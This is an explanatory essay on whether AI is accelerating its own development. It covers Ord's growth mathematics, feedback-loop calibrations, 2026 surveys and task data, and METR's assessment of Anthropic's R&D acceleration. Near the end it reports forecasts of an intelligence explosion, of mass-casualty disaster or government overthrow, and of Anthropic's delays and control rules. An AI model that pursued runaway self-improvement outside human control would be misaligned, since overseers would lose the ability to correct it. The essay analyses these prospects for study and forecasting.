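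Ord proves that growth to infinity by a fixed date requires capability to grow without limit and the cycles to shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Cycles that halve in length each time, like the doublings in Yudkowsky's old sketch, shrink quickly enough, but cycles of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, because their total length grows without limit. The size of the gain in each cycle matters surprisingly little. With the second set of cycles, no gain per cycle is large enough for capability to reach infinity by any date.

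Some feedback loops in AI development take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting its own instructions. But these improvements probably run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Training a new model takes far longer, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening their own training, but didn't suggest this could continue indefinitely.

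In the scenario Ord finds most plausible, progress starts at its human pace, accelerates as AI takes over and the cycles get shorter, settles into steady exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. This rules out an explosion only in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use. It would still be an explosion in the ordinary sense if the steady phase were fast and lasted a while. Ord warns that running human-style progress ten times faster, with no acceleration after that, would pack a decade of progress into every year.

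His argument also weakens the tests that other researchers propose, because measuring returns over the last two years can't settle whether growth is heading for infinity. That depends on the whole future course of the process. He still counts high returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against one.

### A calibration from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues go furthest in trying to estimate the feedback loop with current numbers. They ask whether one more doubling of software efficiency would lead to enough extra research to produce the next doubling at least as fast. That depends on the product of three quantities: the returns to research (*r*), the gain in AI capability from more efficient software, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI.

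They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each doubling of training compute came with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. With *r* at 1, acceleration can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points also double the research effort. That is about 15% more effort per point, and one point separates Claude Opus 4.7 from Claude Opus 4.8.

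The estimate of the actual figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two models, Anthropic engineers who answered a survey put their own speed-up at about four times. That is two doublings in 16 points, or one every 8 points, which is about 9% per point. Sustaining an acceleration required a doubling every 4.5 points, so the loop was too weak.

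I would not rely heavily on this result, and neither would they. They think the fourfold speed-up is probably an overestimate, and a speed-up in engineering raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. Both corrections would weaken the loop. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and returns have probably risen over that time, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. The threshold also depends on *r*. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, *r* is 2.1 and research effort only has to double every 9.5 points. The same survey would then put Anthropic past the threshold. The conclusion that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way therefore depends on using the lower estimate of past progress.

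In a separate note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Passing it would not guarantee an explosion either, because the three quantities can fall again. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of model development but not others. If a training run splits its computing power equally between two processes and AI can improve only one, then even reducing that process's computing needs to zero would only halve the total. Further progress would then depend on improving the other process. Some improvements also have obvious limits. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

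The gain in research effort from a more capable model is the quantity we have the least evidence about. Estimating it will take data rather than better theory, and an AI company could collect that data directly by giving some research teams a newer model than others and comparing how much they get done.

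## 2026: measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Most of the 2026 data on how much AI helps AI researchers came from the companies that sell the AI. They published staff surveys, counts of code and records of what their models did without help. In the autumn, Anthropic also let outside evaluators examine its internal data. All of this is weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

Faster progress in AI alone isn't evidence that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. AI was hardly speeding up anyone's research at that time, so something else must have caused most of the change.

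### Surveys and lines of code

In April, Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model had made staff about four times as productive met with disbelief. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, on a straightforward reading, Anthropic would find AI help no more valuable than having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The post called a speed-up of that kind very unlikely.

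People can easily overestimate this sort of gain. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and becomes four times faster, the same work takes 70% as long, so the researcher is only about 1.4 times as fast overall.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median estimate was that AI tools had increased the value of respondents' work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents thought they worked about three times as fast. Asked about different dates, they estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were that large. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. There were problems with the sample and the framing of the questions, and METR's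 earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But when code takes less effort to write, people also use it for less valuable things, so eight times as much code amounts to less than eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried several standard economic models of this effect, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.

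Kwa assumed that a line of code was still as good and as concise as one written before 2025. That's doubtful, because people have little reason to keep code short when a machine writes and reads it. He presented the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed.

### Research without human help

In July, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could do a whole piece of research, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, so the answers couldn't be in the training data, and had the papers' authors judge the results. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question. Still,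 the agents fell short in the part of research that automated tests are worst at checking.

In September, OpenAI published data on far more cases, showing how often its models completed internal research tasks with and without help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, discussed the data in a guest post on the Noahpinion blog. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without intervention 86% of the time. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year.

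Naam used a rule of thumb to convert benchmark scores into task lengths, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage four-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 16 times the task length OpenAI had observed. He admitted that the tasks weren't comparable, but thought the gap was too large to be explained by the difference in tasks.

His inference about autonomy is reasonable, because a system that needs help with one short task in seven can't run a research project by itself. The data are weaker evidence of how much faster the researchers worked, because a task counts against the model even if it needed only one sentence of advice. Researchers may also give better models harder tasks of the same nominal length, so success rates could stay flat while the models became much more useful.

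In September, Anthropic published its own index, for which it had its models rate how much of its research AI was doing. The share that Claude "led", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Naam pointed out that the models helped with or led more than 90% of research tasks in the index but completed none autonomously. These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because AI can take part in nearly everything a laboratory does and still need people for nearly all of it.

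### Naam's estimate of the loop

Naam expected AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but he doubted that this would cause an intelligence explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

On the simplest reading, the present feedback loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, where a loop with a strength of 1 just sustains itself. If researchers made AI 10% better by their own efforts, the better AI would help them find another 1% to 2%. Each further gain would be a tenth to a fifth the size of the one before. The total would be about 11% to 12.5%, so AI would be improving itself, but by too little for most people to notice.

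This loop is much weaker than the one in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, which works out at a strength of about 0.56 (4.5 ÷ 8), though they thought that figure was probably too high. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, data on staffing and spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

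Their main public evidence is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three models that the public had never used. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the last of them finished training in September or October.

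METR treated this as one piece of evidence among several. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. They had previously thought a large acceleration was unlikely, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on computing power.

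The confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores but not for every choice of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different analyses of the benchmarks. When METR included models from other laboratories, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR listed Anthropic's possibly low growth between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. A company that is behind can learn from what its competitors have already done, so it may improve quickly for a while without anything unusual happening at the frontier. The other reasons were that AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and that METR might have given too little weight to causes other than AI. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI had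 sometimes understated practical improvements.

METR was confident that training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of it was growing no faster than before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that a burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the faster progress but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably been important in late 2025.

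The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace at which Anthropic improved its models rose from 1 to 1.9, AI was responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without that help, the pace would still have risen to 1.18. If the pace had risen only to 1.4, AI would have been responsible for 0.32.

People at Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, and METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in its latest view.

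Staff using the best internal model estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

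Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

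This explanation is plausible, but it would also be convenient for a company with weak evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations but depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models. There is no sign that Anthropic changed METR's conclusions. But readers have to take the estimate of AI's share largely on trust, and that figure matters most for an intelligence explosion, since any company that found a better way to work could also reach the 1.9.

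### Anthropic's earlier figures and its threshold

Anthropic had published several lower estimates. Its August risk report said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than two times. METR reviewed both the public and private versions of the report and said that the public one understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) collects the later documents as well.

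| Estimate | Speed compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's November assessment | 1.9 |

A system card is the safety document that a company publishes with a model. The September figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It was a minimum, so METR's 1.9 is consistent with it. METR's figure is higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released, so the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't show that progress sped up between the two estimates.

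The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters to Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. One threshold in the policy is a doubled pace of improvement, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. The policy compares the pace partly with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much, which is a stricter standard than average past progress. The trend must also seem likely to produce further acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting these conditions.

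On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in the system card that this model probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is going.

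Anthropic's announcement adds little to METR's evidence that the feedback is strong. It was a forecast rather than a new measurement, and Anthropic didn't say how much acceleration it expected or when. A company still has a good reason to base decisions on expectations, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened.

### How much faster the researchers must be

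METR measured the pace of improvement in the models. Researchers must have sped up by considerably more than that, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She reasons as follows:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have sped up by more than the total did. If compute had supplied a third of the earlier progress, doubling the total would require algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. If it had supplied half, they would have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
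2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, progress rises with the square root of the work. Going 2 to 3 times as fast then requires 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months, researchers need still more help to maintain the new pace, perhaps 10 times as much work as they could do without AI.

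Cotra says this final figure is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the second step. If researchers could replace experiments with thinking more easily than she assumes, a much smaller increase in work would be enough. She notes that the estimate of ten times is surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak evidence, because the estimate could have come out well above or below ten, and METR gave the staff polls very little weight.

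The third step matters more than the number, because Anthropic needs its AI to become more and more helpful to keep progressing twice as fast. Suppose that AI made every researcher ten times as productive last year and then stopped becoming more helpful. The laboratory would keep that gain, but ideas would continue to get harder to find while its effective workforce grew only as fast as it could hire people. Progress would gradually fall back towards its old pace.

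### Whether the cause is AI or money

Some objections concern what "caused by AI" means. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes his newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, accepts the study as good evidence of what he calls weak recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps to produce better versions of itself, as railways carried the materials for more railways. He sees almost no evidence at Anthropic or OpenAI of strong recursion, in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people still do most of the specifying.

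The distinction is useful because it shows that a doubled pace doesn't prove AI has already taken over its own development. But it concerns who does the work, not how fast the work goes, and Ball thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress than anything so far. Weak recursion also may not stay weak, since the human share of the work can shrink a little with each model.

Ball also points out that laboratories need compute to run models as well as to train them. Claude runs on chips when it writes code or designs an experiment for Anthropic, and laboratories have greatly increased the computing power they use to run models. METR could therefore be right that AI caused the acceleration and training compute didn't, but the acceleration could still have depended on buying more chips. Other sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were also speaking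 for themselves, made the same point or complained about a lack of rigour.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano compared the acceleration with Anthropic's inputs. According to Naam's summary in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it, and they left open how much of the gain came from AI. This conflicts less with METR's finding than it seems to, because some of the money paid for AI labour. But it does limit what anyone can infer about a self-sustaining loop, because a laboratory that gets twice the progress by spending much more on AI workers will have to find still more money to do so again.

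Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. The company had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Spending like this could keep AI progress accelerating for some time, but the acceleration would depend on investors' money as well as on AI's own improvements.

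In November, OpenAI released more data on unaided work. After allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, Naam estimated that OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks 16 minutes long. A similar chart from Google gave about nine minutes. Converting benchmark scores into task lengths suggested a figure 33 times higher than OpenAI's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied.

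Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR timed generally skilled programmers on its benchmark, and an expert in the relevant field could sometimes finish as much as ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Even so, slow growth in unaided work is evidence against the view that people will soon have no part in the work, although it doesn't contradict METR's finding about assisted work.

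### Why a doubled pace is not yet an explosion

A feedback loop can make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate. Let *k* be the strength of the loop, like the *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor. If *k* is below 1, an improvement and all the gains that follow from it add up to 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) times the original improvement.

If people supply new improvements at a steady rate, the loop multiplies that rate by the same factor. With *k* at 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop, and it stays at that speed. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if *k* is at least 1.

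The formula also gives a rough estimate of *k* from METR's numbers. The table assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, however large the acceleration was, and that progress has settled at its new pace. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be 1.18 times as fast without AI's help, so *k* is 1 − 1.18/1.9, or about 0.38.

| Pace compared with the past | Basis | Pace without AI's help | *k* |
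|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest choice of method | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| 1.4 | Other laboratories' models included | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 1.18 | 0.38 |
| 2.9 | Highest choice of method | 1.38 | 0.52 |

Every value is well below 1. Naam's 0.1 to 0.2 is near the bottom of the range. If the main estimate is right, the loop would have to become about 2.6 times stronger to sustain itself, rather than the 5 to 10 times that Naam's figures imply.

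These figures could be too low or too high. Anthropic's models improved rapidly during 2026, and the benefits of the latest ones had hardly begun to show by October. If *k* has risen recently, a trend covering the whole year won't show it, and the loop might even be past the threshold. A single large improvement in AI assistants could also have produced a temporary burst, in which case *k* is lower than the table suggests. One year of data isn't enough to tell which of these is true.

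### The November forecasts

METR's assessment alarmed both people who had expected fast progress and some who hadn't. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They were right to change their minds, since a forecaster who expects a speed-up of 1.2 times and then sees evidence for 1.9 has probably misjudged something about how research works.

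Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several later forecasts that went much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote that an intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. According to Mother Jones, most people in AI safety still thought such extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

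Neither remark includes a probability, and Christiano's isn't strictly a forecast of an explosion, because AI could cause a disaster without first improving itself very far. But his remark is striking because he is the leading defender of a gradual takeoff and had expected the world economy to speed up first. An acceleration that appears in one company's internal data while the economy grows at close to its usual rate looks more like what Yudkowsky had predicted in reply to him.

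Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It would compound if, for example, AI made researchers ten times faster now, and each better model arrived sooner and sped them up by a larger factor. The time between models would then shrink, as it did in Yudkowsky's old sketch. METR's data show a faster pace, but not that the pace keeps rising in this way.

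Benjamin Todd extrapolated a different series, Anthropic's ratings of how much research Claude leads. He thought Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Several methods now give similar dates, which lends the dates some support, but the methods aren't independent because most use data from Anthropic. None has been tested on the last part of the job, choosing what to investigate and deciding whether to believe the answer.

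### Telling a one-time speed-up from compounding

Later readings of the same index could distinguish between the possibilities fairly soon. The figures below are illustrative and compare the pace in successive half-years with the pace before October 2025.

| What is happening | First half-year | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large gain from AI assistants | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
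| Steady feedback, with *k* below 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Compounding | 2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

A single reading of 2.6 wouldn't be enough, because METR's interval for one year already runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Two or three in a row would be hard to dismiss. The index would also need problems that the best models still fail, or scores would level off for lack of harder questions.

The measurements would be easier to interpret with a record of what Anthropic spent to achieve the progress they track. If progress speeds up while spending on training, experiments and AI labour grows no faster than before, the models are probably improving the research process. If spending also grows faster, the acceleration may last only while Anthropic can fund it.

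Results from other laboratories would help test the suspicion that Anthropic was catching up. If a company already at the frontier also doubled its pace, that explanation would fail. A fall in the share of work that only people can do would also matter, and OpenAI's series on unaided tasks is the best public measure of that so far. If the figure in that series rose from 16 minutes to several hours, for the same kinds of task and standard of success, Naam would have to give up one of his main reasons for doubt.

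Anthropic's precautions may make the next measurements harder to interpret. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* reports that the company postponed training its next flagship model from November to January 2027 to improve security and its controls on the model's behaviour. It also reports an experimental rule that bars staff from using a new frontier model to develop more powerful ones for the first 14 days after training. This wait directly lengthens each development cycle. If the pace of progress falls early in 2027, analysts will have to work out how much of the fall came from weaker feedback and how much from Anthropic's decision to slow down.
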